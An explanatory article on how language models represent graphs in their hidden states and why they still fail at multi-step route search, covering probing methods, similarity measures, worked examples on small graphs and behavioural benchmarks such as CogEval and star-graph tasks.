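# When a language model encodes a graph but fails to search it: probe evidence and behaviour compared

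## What does it mean to encode a graph and still fail to search it?

A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge links two nodes. Road networks, family trees and the rooms of a building can all be represented as graphs, and many everyday questions about them require finding a route from one node to another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a graph as text, but they often make mistakes when a route has several steps. Their routes may use edges that do not exist, go in circles or start in the wrong direction. How often this happens depends heavily on the model, its training and whether it writes out its reasoning before answering.

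Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, gave route-finding problems to eight models, including GPT-4, and saw both invented routes and loops. They suggested that the models might lack a *cognitive map*, the psychologists' term for an internal representation of how places or things connect, and might also fail to work out a route from such a map. Researchers can test the first suggestion on some models by inspecting the numbers the model computes while it reads. Several groups have since done this and recovered parts of a graph from models that then failed on tasks built on it. A missing map therefore can't fully explain the failures of those models.

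### Searching a six-node graph by hand

Take six nodes, A to F, and six edges: A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E, D–E and E–F. Each edge works in both directions.

```
A --- B --- D
|           |
C --------- E --- F
```

A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next. A–B–D–E–F is a path from A to F with four edges, and A–C–E–F is one with three. No path from A to F has fewer than three edges, so A–C–E–F is the shortest path, and the graph distance from A to F is 3.

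Breadth-first search finds shortest paths by working outwards from the start, one edge at a time. It keeps a *search frontier*, the set of nodes it has reached at its current depth. At each step it replaces the frontier with all the unseen neighbours of the nodes in it.

| Depth | Search frontier | Edges to unseen nodes | Nodes seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {A} | A–B, A–C | A |
| 1 | {B, C} | B–D, C–E | A, B, C |
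| 2 | {D, E} | E–F | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | {F} | none; goal reached | all six |

The edge D–E adds nothing at depth 2, since the search has already reached both nodes. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Breadth-First Search* describe the frontiers as level sets, where the frontier at depth *i* holds exactly the nodes at distance *i* from the start. To recover the path, the algorithm stores each node's *parent*, the node from which the search reached it. F's parent is E, E's is C and C's is A. Reversing that chain gives the path A, C, E, F.

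The algorithm expands the frontier three times and then traces back through the parents before it can tell whether to leave A by B or by C. Nothing near A distinguishes the two, because B and C have two edges each. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) builds its test graphs around this property. Its star graphs have several branches of identical length running out from a source node, with the target on one of them, so no local cue favours any branch. Only the first move is hard, since every later node on a branch has a single continuation. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) uses the same idea to measure difficulty. Its *lookahead* is the number of breadth-first iterations needed to find the goal, or to establish that every path to the goal runs through one particular neighbour of the start. For the route from A to F, the lookahead is three.

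Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes and backs up when it gets stuck. Taking neighbours in alphabetical order, it visits A, B, D, E and C, finds nothing new at C, returns to E and reaches F. The resulting path, A–B–D–E–F, is valid but one edge longer than the shortest path. A search can also run backward from the goal. From F the frontier becomes {E}, then {C, D}, then {A, B}. The search reaches A through C, so C is the first move. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) treats forward propagation and backward tracing as two natural strategies for a language model. Failing to find the table's forward frontiers inside a model therefore does not show that the model does no search.

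### What a transformer computes while it reads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a further computation transforms the result. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*, so a 300-token prompt produces 12,000 hidden states in a 40-layer model. If the prompt mentions node D five times, D has five hidden states at every layer, which can differ because each reflects only the text up to that mention.

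The model uses the final hidden state of the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore produces a path such as A–C–E–F one token at a time, and the choice of each node depends on those already written.

A language model that must answer immediately has to do the whole search within its layers before it outputs the first move. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can list the search frontier (the nodes it has found but not yet explored) in the text, read it back and extend it. Reasoning models, which are trained to produce long chains of thought, do this, so a result about one kind of model may not apply to the other.

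Probe evidence is also harder to get than behavioural evidence, because it requires access to a model's hidden states. Anyone can read these if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), but the companies behind the strongest models mostly share only their models' text output. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) measured hidden states in open-weight models, but they could only ask Google's Gemini models to describe the graph in words.

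Researchers usually read hidden states with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property from them while the language model stays frozen. A probe might take the hidden states of nodes D and E and predict whether an edge joins them. If it beats suitable baselines, such as a predictor given only the words of the prompt, the property counts as *decodable*.

### Four claims about a model and a graph

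Suppose a model has read the six edges and receives the instruction to give the shortest path from A to F. People who say that it "has" the graph or "can search" it may mean any of these:

- **The graph is decodable.** A probe recovers from the hidden states that D and E are neighbours and that A and D are not.
- **The model uses the graph.** If a researcher edits the hidden states so that they no longer encode the edge C–E, the answer changes to the detour A–B–D–E–F.
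- **The model computes a search over the graph.** Something in its computation plays the part of {B, C}, {D, E}, {F}, or of another search procedure, before the answer appears.
- **The rollout is correct.** Left to continue from its own moves, the model writes A, C, E, F.

A probe can decode a graph from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use the graph. The prompt contains all six edges, and every hidden state is a function of the prompt, so the hidden states almost certainly retain some trace of the edges. A probe could still decode D–E from a model that ignored the graph and answered with the last node name in the text. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, compare this with what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that would not show that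 the retina recognises objects, because the decoder would be recognising them.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* for a given context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context, and *inert* if it does not, for example when it is decodable but unused. From their experiments, they judged representations of this kind "largely inert" in the open-weight models they tested. For the distinction they cite deCharms and Zador (2000), *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, a neuroscience review that separates a neural signal's content, the information it carries, from its function, its effect on cognition and behaviour. In one hypothetical example from the review, two neurons respond identically to visual motion, but one has no axon and so cannot pass its signal on. An experimenter could decode motion equally well from either, but only the neuron with an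 axon can affect the animal's cognition or behaviour. In another example, a neuron finely tuned to complex sounds affects a sleeping animal only by triggering a startle at loud noises, although the same signal may do much more when the animal is awake. Inertness therefore has to be relative to a situation. A model might use its encoding of the graph to continue a list of edges but not use it when asked for a route.

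To establish function, deCharms and Zador turn to perturbation, which means disturbing the signal and observing what changes. The results can mislead, as their example of a pacemaker neuron shows. The neuron fires at a constant rate and keeps a circuit in step, so the circuit fails without it even though it carries no information about the stimulus. Similarly, damaging part of a language model can ruin its routes even if that part held nothing about the graph. A targeted edit that has a predicted effect is much better evidence that the model uses the encoded graph, for example if removing the edge C–E makes the model take the detour through B.

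A model can use an encoded graph without searching it. It might step to any neighbour it has not yet visited. Its moves would depend on the encoded edges, and editing an edge would change them, but at A it would pick B or C without regard to F. A slightly more capable model might step to the neighbour whose hidden state is nearest to that of F. If distances among hidden states mirror distances in the graph, this rule produces the correct path A, C, E, F without the model ever keeping a frontier, since C is two edges from F and B is three. Ivanova and colleagues make the general point that showing a feature to be causally relevant does not establish which mechanism processes it.

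Decoding an agent's next move is also weak evidence of search. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a probe that decoded an agent's next action about 66 percent of the time once the agent had finished reasoning, while the best result for a sequence of five actions was 7.3 percent. Five actions are harder to decode correctly than one whether or not the agent has planned them, so the gap does not prove that the agent lacked a plan, but it does show that the one-step result establishes little.

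Finally, a model may carry out all or much of a search and still write a wrong path. It might expand the frontier correctly to {D, E}, run out of layers before it reaches F, and guess. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* compares hidden states with breadth-first frontiers and finds some alignment in a model trained on step-by-step proofs, though the model does very poorly on problems longer than those it was trained on. This alignment is a correlation and does not prove that the model searched.

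Errors can also accumulate as the model writes. In *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, Podstawski (2026) fine-tuned two small models to choose one action at a time while an outside program tracked the algorithm's state. He compared *step accuracy*, the share of single moves that are right when the model starts from a correct state, with the share of complete *rollouts* that are right when the model continues from its own moves. For Llama-3.2-1B on breadth-first search, step accuracy was 99.90 percent and rollout accuracy was 97.33 percent. On Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths when edges have different lengths, they were 83.54 and 13.33 percent. Some of that drop would occur even if errors were independent. These runs take about 25 moves, and a model with an independent 99 percent chance of getting each move right would complete 25 without error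 only 78 percent of the time. Podstawski cautions that the gap alone does not prove that a model copes badly with states created by its own mistakes.

A model can produce a correct rollout without searching, so the four claims are not a sequence in which each requires the one before. On the six-node graph, choosing at random between B and C gives the correct first move half the time. One prompt in the CogEval study describes two routes, one ending at a chest with 10 dollars and the other at a chest with 50, and the model has to choose which room to enter first. It can answer correctly by recalling the route to the 50 dollars. Momennejad and colleagues found that the models appeared competent only on simpler tasks of this sort, where a memorised route was enough.

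Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, makes similar distinctions in studying whether models represent options they do not take. He requires separate evidence for the content a model represents, the computation that constructs it, and its causal influence on the choice. He also cautions that a failed probe is evidence only about that probe and the place it was applied. In one of his experiments, a probe scored 0.521 at identifying which of two unchosen routes continued, where guessing gives 0.5. He does not conclude from this whether the model represented the route.

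### Dissociation, and why the cause of a failure matters

Here, a *dissociation* means that a probe or similarity result beats its baselines on the same graphs where the model's behaviour fails. A probe's success on small graphs and the model's failure on large ones do not count as a dissociation. Neither does a probe result that is no better than a prediction from the prompt's wording.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a clean case from outside graph search. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a balanced set and so scored 50 percent, but a probe on its hidden states classified 89.8 percent of the same questions correctly.

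Some interpretability work uses "dissociation" for a stronger, causal result. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) claims a "double dissociation" between the parts of a model that encode a concept and the parts that produce its output. Disabling components that only the probe depended on lowered the probe's score for the concept but did not change the generated token. The weaker sense is useful because it leaves the cause open. A model that shows a dissociation on the six-node graph may never use the encoded edges, may use them without searching, or may search and then make a mistake when writing the answer.

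The right remedy depends on why the model fails. If the model never formed the graph, it needs better input, such as a full list of edges instead of scattered hints or a longer sample of the graph, or more training on such material. If it has the graph but cannot use it, more of the same input may not help. Lepori and colleagues gave their open-weight models longer contexts and saw no improvement. They speculate that targeted training might help, or interventions that make the encoded structure available to earlier layers, but they offer no tested solution. A model that uses the graph without searching it may instead need more layers or room to write out intermediate steps, and one that makes mistakes while writing may need an outside check on each move.

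*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) sorts individual failures along these lines. It trains a probe to predict whether a candidate answer to a planning problem is valid and compares the probe's prediction with the model's own verdict. Cases where the probe is right and the output wrong are called "externalization failures" (32.0 percent of all samples), and cases where both are wrong are called "latent absent" (18.0 percent). On this account, prompting can draw on a correct internal judgement only in externalization failures. These labels are less reliable than they look, because the probe was right 66 percent of the time on average and the output 50 percent, so the probe would be right and the output wrong in about 33 percent of cases (0.66 × 0.50) even if the two were statistically independent. The probe's higher average accuracy is still evidence that the hidden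 states carry information missing from the output, but it does not identify which wrong answers a better prompt would correct.

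## How do probes and similarity measures reveal a graph in hidden states?

Probes and similarity measures need one vector per node, but a node usually has many hidden states, one for each mention at each layer. Researchers therefore choose which mentions and layers to read and how to combine the hidden states. They then train a probe on the vectors or compare distances between the vectors with distances in the graph.

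### From many mentions to one vector

Much of the evidence comes from *graph tracing*, a task that Park, Lee and colleagues devised in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025). They placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid and took a random walk over it, moving to a neighbouring word at each step. The language model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, read the sequence of words and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word. Because the placement is random, the words' ordinary meanings don't indicate which words are neighbours.

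At each point in the sequence, Park and colleagues took the 50 most recent tokens and averaged each word's hidden states at a given layer, which gives sixteen vectors per layer for sixteen words. Lepori and colleagues used the same window for grids. For nodes arranged in a line, their prompts listed random pairs of adjacent nodes instead of a walk, and the window covered 50 pairs. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) re-examines the grid experiment. It averages over the last 200 positions of a 1,400-token sequence and uses layer 26 of Llama's 32.

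A window of 50 tokens contains few mentions of each word. In a long random walk, how often a node appears is proportional to its number of edges. On a 4-by-4 grid, a corner word therefore appears about twice in the window and a central word about four times. On a 5-by-5 grid, a corner word appears only 1.25 times on average, so its average vector will often be a single hidden state.

Averaging can also create structure. Suppose each hidden state holds its own word plus a trace of the word before it. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so a mention of D carries a trace of whichever neighbour came before it, such as B or E. The average over many mentions then holds D plus the average of all its neighbours, even if no single hidden state does. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes that attention heads that copy the previous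 token produce roughly this mixture.

Other experiments read hidden states at different token positions. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) studied logical proofs, where each node is a statement and each edge runs from a premise to a conclusion. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, has directed edges that never form a loop.) For each node, they gave the model all the facts and rules, appended that node's statement, and averaged the hidden states over the statement's tokens. In the basic version of the experiment, the model had not yet generated any reasoning. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models for routes through small trees and read the hidden states of the node names in the final answer. Some of their models had already written a long chain of thought, so those hidden states could reflect distances that the model had worked out in text.

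### Linear probes for edges, distance and depth

To predict whether an edge joins two nodes, Zhong and colleagues subtract one node's vector from the other's, take the absolute value of each coordinate and compute a weighted sum:

$$P(\text{edge between } u \text{ and } v)=\sigma\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\,|\mathbf{z}_u-\mathbf{z}_v|\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_u$ and $\mathbf{z}_v$ are the node vectors, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts only the weights $\mathbf{w}$. Most pairs of nodes have no edge, so Zhong and colleagues give the true edges extra weight during training.

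This probe is scored with F1 rather than accuracy because most pairs of nodes are not edges. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted edges that exist, with recall, the share of existing edges that the probe finds. On a 4-by-4 grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are edges, so a probe that always predicted "no edge" would be 80 percent accurate, but its F1 would be zero because it would find no edges.

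Their distance probe uses the same absolute differences but predicts a number, and it is trained to reduce squared error. They score it with Spearman correlation, which compares how the predicted and true distances are ranked, and average the result over graphs. They define distance as the length of the longest directed path between two statements and leave out pairs that no directed path connects. This definition suits a proof, where a conclusion can be derived only after the premise that takes the most steps to reach, but a good score is not evidence that the model represents shortest paths.

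Dawes and colleagues use a projection probe, which looks for a small subspace in which straight-line distance matches tree distance:

$$\hat d(u,v)=\lVert B\mathbf{x}_u-B\mathbf{x}_v\rVert$$

They first reduce each hidden state to ten coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The matrix $B$ then maps these ten coordinates to a vector of two to five coordinates. With five, the probe has 50 adjustable numbers. Training minimises the mean squared error between $\hat d$ and the true distance.

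A depth probe needs only one node at a time, since depth in a tree is a node's distance from the root. Dawes and colleagues predict depth from the ten coordinates by ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. Zhong and colleagues instead train their probe to rank statements by depth. When one statement is one level deeper than another, the loss falls as the deeper statement's score rises relative to the other's.

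All these scores should come from examples the probe did not see in training. Dawes and colleagues trained on half of 1,000 route problems and computed mean squared error and Pearson correlation on the other half. They randomly reassigned the node labels for each tree, so a probe generally could not succeed by memorising that node 2 lies next to node 5. The separation is imperfect for the smallest trees, which have three nodes and only six possible labellings. Because 83 of the problems used these trees, the same labelled tree must have appeared in both halves. Splitting node pairs from the same graph between training and test would be much worse, since the probe could learn the graph from the training pairs.

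Zhong and colleagues also combine their three probes to rebuild the whole graph. They take the node with the greatest predicted depth as the final conclusion and point every candidate edge from the shallower node to the deeper one. For every other node, they keep the most probable outgoing edge, then add any further edges that pass thresholds tuned on separate data. This procedure always yields a graph without loops, so only the number of correct edges is evidence about the model.

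### Dirichlet energy and distance correlation

Two other measures require no training. *Dirichlet energy* adds up the squared distances between the vectors of adjacent nodes. Lepori and colleagues normalise it by the same sum over all pairs:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert \mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2}$$

$\mathbf{h}_i$ is the averaged vector of node $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are adjacent and 0 otherwise. A lower value means neighbours lie closer together relative to other pairs.

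Without the denominator, the energy also falls when all the vectors move closer together, and it reaches zero if every node has the same vector. Park and colleagues used this unnormalised version. They argued that the vectors had not collapsed in this way, because their plots showed distinct nodes. When they repeated the analysis on vectors rescaled to a fixed variance, the results were similar but noisier.

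*Distance correlation* takes every pair into account:

$$D=\operatorname{Corr}\left(\lVert \mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert,\; d_G(i,j)\right)$$

$d_G(i,j)$ is the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$ in the graph. Lepori and colleagues use Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between two nodes. On a complete grid, this equals the number of edges on a shortest path. On a ring, the distance is the number of edges along the shorter way round.

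### A worked example on a ring of six nodes

Number the nodes of a ring from 1 to 6, so that 1 is adjacent to 2 and 6. Give each node $i$ a unit vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, with all six at right angles to one another. These vectors contain no trace of the ring. Now add to each the average of its two neighbours' unit vectors, which is the mixing rule from *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*:

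$$\mathbf{v}_i=\mathbf{e}_i+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{e}_{i-1}+\mathbf{e}_{i+1}\right)$$

Node 1 becomes (1, ½, 0, 0, 0, ½), node 2 becomes (½, 1, ½, 0, 0, 0), and so on around the ring. The ring is symmetric, so one example of each graph distance is enough.

| Graph distance | Example | Difference between the vectors | Squared distance | Distance | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nodes 1 and 2 | (½, −½, −½, 0, 0, ½) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
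| 2 | nodes 1 and 3 | (1, 0, −1, −½, 0, ½) | 2.5 | 1.58 | 6 |
| 3 | nodes 1 and 4 | (1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½) | 3 | 1.73 | 3 |

The squared distances of the six adjacent pairs add up to 6, and those of all 15 pairs add up to 6 × 1 + 6 × 2.5 + 3 × 3 = 30. The normalised Dirichlet energy is therefore 6/30 = 0.20. Before mixing, every pair had a squared distance of 2, so the energy was (6 × 2)/(15 × 2) = 0.40.

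Over the 15 pairs, the mean graph distance is 1.8 and the mean vector distance is 1.379. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 3.333. The squared deviations add up to 8.4 for the graph distances and 1.481 for the vector distances. The distance correlation is therefore 3.333/√(8.4 × 1.481), or about 0.94.

This sum includes only pairs of different nodes. Before mixing, all the vector distances between them are equal, so the correlation is undefined. If it also included each node's zero distance to itself, the same unmixed vectors would score 0.70 only because of those zero distances.

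An energy value is also hard to interpret without the baseline for unrelated vectors on the same graph, which is the number of edges divided by the number of node pairs. This baseline is 0.40 for the six-node ring, 0.20 for a 4-by-4 grid and 0.08 for a line of 25 nodes. An energy of 0.20 is therefore clear evidence of structure on the ring but no evidence of it on the grid.

Energy can be low even when the vectors encode very little of the graph. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 share one vector and nodes 4, 5 and 6 share another. Only two of the ring's six edges cross between the halves, while nine of the 15 node pairs do, so the energy is 2/9, or 0.22. That is almost as low as for the mixed vectors, although the shared vectors encode only which half a node belongs to. Distance correlation differs more between the two cases, at 0.51 for the shared vectors and 0.94 for the mixed ones.

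PCA plots are another common way to display such structure. Plotted on their first two principal components, which account for 90 percent of the variance, the mixed vectors for the six nodes form a regular hexagon. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* makes the same kind of plot for a 4-by-4 grid, using random vectors with 4,096 coordinates. The plot shows no pattern before mixing and a clear grid after one round of mixing.

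### Representational similarity analysis

Distance correlation is one case of *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience. RSA builds two tables of pairwise dissimilarities for a set of items, such as the nodes of a graph. One table holds the distances between the items' hidden states, and the other holds the distances that a hypothesis predicts. The researcher correlates the two tables, counting each pair once, and repeats this for each layer. The second table can come from many sources. For example, Pinier (2025) compared language models with both human data and an idealised reference table, on a task without graphs.

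Many researchers use rank correlation here because a hypothesis often predicts which pairs should be farther apart, but not by how much. On the six-node ring, the vector distances always rise with graph distance, so the Spearman correlation is exactly 1. The Pearson correlation is lower because the step from 1.58 to 1.73 is much smaller than the step from 1 to 1.58.

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* uses whole problems, rather than single nodes, as items to test whether small trained models track a search. For each problem, it takes the hidden state at one position and writes the search frontier at one depth as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry per node label. With labels A to F, the frontier {B, C} becomes 011000 and {D, E} becomes 000110. If problems with similar frontiers have similar hidden states, the rank correlation is positive. Repeating the calculation for every position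 and depth shows whether later positions match deeper frontiers.

Its frontiers differ slightly from those of textbook breadth-first search. The frontier at depth *d* contains every node reachable by a path of exactly *d* edges, including nodes the search has already seen. If edges run from r to a, r to b and a to b, then b is in both the first and second frontiers.

### When the graph occupies only part of the space

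RSA and Dirichlet energy count every coordinate, so large differences unrelated to the graph can hide the graph's structure. For example, the six mixed vectors could have a seventh coordinate that is +1 for odd-numbered nodes and −1 for even-numbered ones. It might represent a difference in meaning, say if animals and tools alternate round the ring. Adding it leaves the first six coordinates unchanged, but distance correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.15 and normalised Dirichlet energy rises to 0.45, worse than the 0.40 for unrelated vectors.

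A trained probe can give the seventh coordinate zero weight and the other six equal weight. The summed absolute differences are then 2, 3 and 4 for graph distances 1, 2 and 3. A cut-off between sums of 2 and 3 identifies every edge, and the sums rank all the distances correctly.

Real models show something similar. Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The first two principal components of the hidden states still showed the days in their usual cycle, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet Llama continued the scrambled sequences well once it had enough context, so a model can behave in line with a graph that does not dominate its hidden states. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two graphs in one prompt and found both graphs at once, in orthogonal subspaces. A single correlation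 between the whole space and either graph would understate what those hidden states contain.

A probe has to learn which coordinates to ignore. With thousands of coordinates and few graphs, it may fit chance patterns in the training data, so its score needs a baseline, such as the score of the same probe trained on shuffled labels. RSA avoids this problem because it has no fitted parameters, though the researcher still chooses the layer, the window and the distance measure.

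Reducing the hidden states before fitting a probe can discard part of the signal. When Dawes and colleagues kept 50 principal components instead of ten, their probes fitted the trees noticeably better. They stayed with ten because removing the larger subspace had a less specific effect on the model's output. A weak probe result on reduced vectors may therefore mean that the reduction removed information about the graph. A weak RSA result also doesn't rule out that a small subspace encodes the graph.

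### Which target matches which part of a search

A probe can only provide evidence about the property it predicts, and a route search involves several properties. The table uses the shortest route from A to F in the six-node graph from the introduction, which has edges A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E, D–E and E–F.

| Probe target | Correct labels for this route | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
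| Local edges | D–E: yes; A–D: no | Whether the model combines edges into paths |
| Global distance | C to F: 2; B to F: 3 | Whether the distances are exact enough to choose a move |
| Current node | C, after the model has written A, C | Whether the model has any plan for the next move |
| Search frontier | {B, C}, then {D, E}, then {F} | Whether the frontier affects the answer |
| Correct next move | C, when the model is at A | How the model arrived at it |

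**Local edges** are the easiest target for a probe because the prompt contains them. If a probe recovers them from a layer, the information is still present in that layer, so a failed route can't be explained by the model losing the edges while reading.

A high correlation with **global distance** is still weak evidence, though the test looks demanding because nodes several edges apart never appear next to each other in a walk. The ring's vectors contain nothing beyond each node's immediate neighbours, yet they score 0.94. On a ring of twelve nodes, the same mixing rule gives 0.77, although every pair at distance 3 or more lies exactly 1.73 apart. Suppose a model on that ring always stepped to the neighbour whose vector is closest to the goal's. When it is four edges from the goal, its two options are 3 and 5 edges away, and both vectors are equally far from the goal's. This rule could not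 choose between them, even though most researchers would report the distance correlation as a success. A better test for route-finding is whether a probe can rank a node's neighbours by their distance to the goal.

**The current node** matters because a search has to track its position. In graph tracing, the current node is the last word of the prompt, so a probe can read it from that word's own vector. Decoding it is informative only when the model has to work it out, for example from moves such as "left, up, up".

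Probing for the **search frontier** is the most direct way to test a claim that the model searches. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for research that identifies the algorithms language models actually learn. *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* applies the idea to graph navigation in Llama-3.1-8B, with breadth-first and depth-first search as the candidate algorithms. The first frontier is just the list of the start node's neighbours, so a probe could recover it from the edges alone. Recovering later frontiers requires combining edges, and a sufficiently powerful probe may do this itself instead of reading the result from the model.

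**The correct next move** is the probe target closest to the behaviour that fails. If a probe finds the right move where the model writes a wrong one, the hidden states held useful information that didn't reach the output. The researcher has to read those states before the model writes the move, and preferably before any chain of thought, which may already spell out the route. Even then, a probe can predict the right move without the model having searched the graph. In the training problems of *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, the neighbour of the start node that led to the right answer tended to have fewer incoming and more outgoing edges than the alternatives. A probe trained on such graphs could beat chance on the first move by using edge counts alone.

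## How does multi-step graph search break down in a model's outputs?

An overall score doesn't show whether a wrong route came from a bad first move, an invented edge or a single mistake late in an otherwise correct sequence. How far models get depends on their generation. In 2023 GPT-4 often failed to find three-step paths, while a Gemini model tested in 2026, which reasons in text before it answers, wrote some correct plans with hundreds of steps.

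### CogEval and the missing-map hypothesis

Momennejad and colleagues designed CogEval, a protocol that tests one ability through many variants of a task, so that the result doesn't depend on a single lucky prompt. They adapted their problems from experiments on how people learn the layout of an environment. The problems used six graphs: a line, trees, and "community" graphs, which have dense clusters with few edges between them. The nodes were rooms, people or objects. Some prompts asked for a path of a given length, and others changed a reward or an edge and asked for a new plan. OpenAI's models answered each prompt 30 times at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens). The other models answered once at each temperature.

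GPT-4's mean score was 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. LLaMA-13B fell from 0.23 to 0.04 over the same range. The community graphs were hardest. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a node one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at temperature 0 and succeeded at most 10 percent of the time at higher temperatures. On these graphs the models also invented edges, went round in loops and took longer routes than necessary. The models often did worse on a 15-node graph than on a 16-node graph with more connections between its clusters, so size alone did not explain the difficulty.

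Momennejad and colleagues suggested that the models lacked a cognitive map. Yet the same models correctly listed the pairs of connected rooms, so some of their failures must have come after they read the edges, when they had to combine them into a route. Listing the edges does not show that a model has a map, since it can copy most of the list from the prompt. Momennejad and colleagues had only outputs to study, so they could not determine whether the models lacked a map or the ability to find a route through it. They named representational analysis as a next step.

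Asking models to write out their reasoning had mixed effects. On one type of shortcut problem, a chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 1.00, but on a version with teleportation the score fell from 0.54 to 0.50. Describing breadth-first search in the prompt helped with some routes inside a cluster but barely helped with routes between clusters. All eight models predate today's reasoning models, so these scores are a historical baseline.

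### Why the first move on a star graph is hard

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reduced route-finding to a single difficult choice with the star graphs that *The Depth Ceiling* later adopted. A small example has two branches, or arms:

```
5 → 2 → 9 → 4
5 → 7 → 1 → 8
```

The model receives the edges in random order, for example 1→8, 5→2, 9→4, 7→1, 2→9, 5→7, and must write the path from 5 to 8. At node 5 it can go to 2 or 7, and nothing about either node indicates which one leads to 8. Before it writes its first move, the model has to trace back from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 7, or follow both branches from 5. After that it needs no search, because it can find the edge that begins with 7, copy the other end, and then do the same for 1.

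Language models are usually trained with *teacher forcing*, which rewards this copying because the model sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each token of the answer. When it has to predict 1, it has already been given the 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, only the first move still provides a training signal for learning to search.

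That one move is a poor training signal. Tracing back from the goal gives the right answer only if every lookup in the chain is right, so a partly correct procedure does no better than a useless one. If a model could perform any of ten operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 possible procedures, and training would give no sign that the model was getting closer to a correct one. This is an informal account of training, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's formal version depends on assumptions about how the model learns.

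A small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, were each trained on up to 200,000 graphs of one shape with random node labels until they fitted the training set perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy stayed at about 1/*d*, the score expected from picking one of the *d* arms at random. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that the models failed even on graphs with two arms of five nodes.

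Two further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time on most graphs, whether or not it led to the goal. When they trained the models to write the path backwards from the goal, accuracy rose sharply, because every node has only one edge leading into it. The models could therefore read and follow edges, but they failed when they had to choose the first node before writing the steps that would identify it.

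### How far can a model search without writing?

*The Depth Ceiling* measures how long an arm a model can handle when it must name the first node immediately. Each model trains on star graphs of a single depth, meaning the number of edges from the start to the target. The only training target is the first node on the correct arm. Since the chance of a lucky guess depends on the number of arms *k*, the paper rescales accuracy into a skill score:

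$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

A skill of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70 percent is a skill of 0.40 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. A model counts as reaching a depth if it does statistically significantly better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth reached |
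|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The failures are abrupt. The small transformer's skill drops from 1.00 at depth 3, with two to five arms, to about 0 at depth 4. Increasing its layers from eight to 32 does not change this. Larger models improve mainly in how many arms they can handle. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reaches depth 5, while GPT-4o reaches depth 4.

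The exact ceilings are less certain than the pattern. At depth 5, Qwen3-32B has a skill of 0.99 on graphs with four or five arms but is at chance with two, three or ten. Two arms should not be harder than five, so whether a model learns the method in a given training run may be partly luck. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, and more data might raise its ceiling, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-5.4's ceiling of 7 is also lenient, since its skill at depth 6 already ranges from 0.36 to 0.76.

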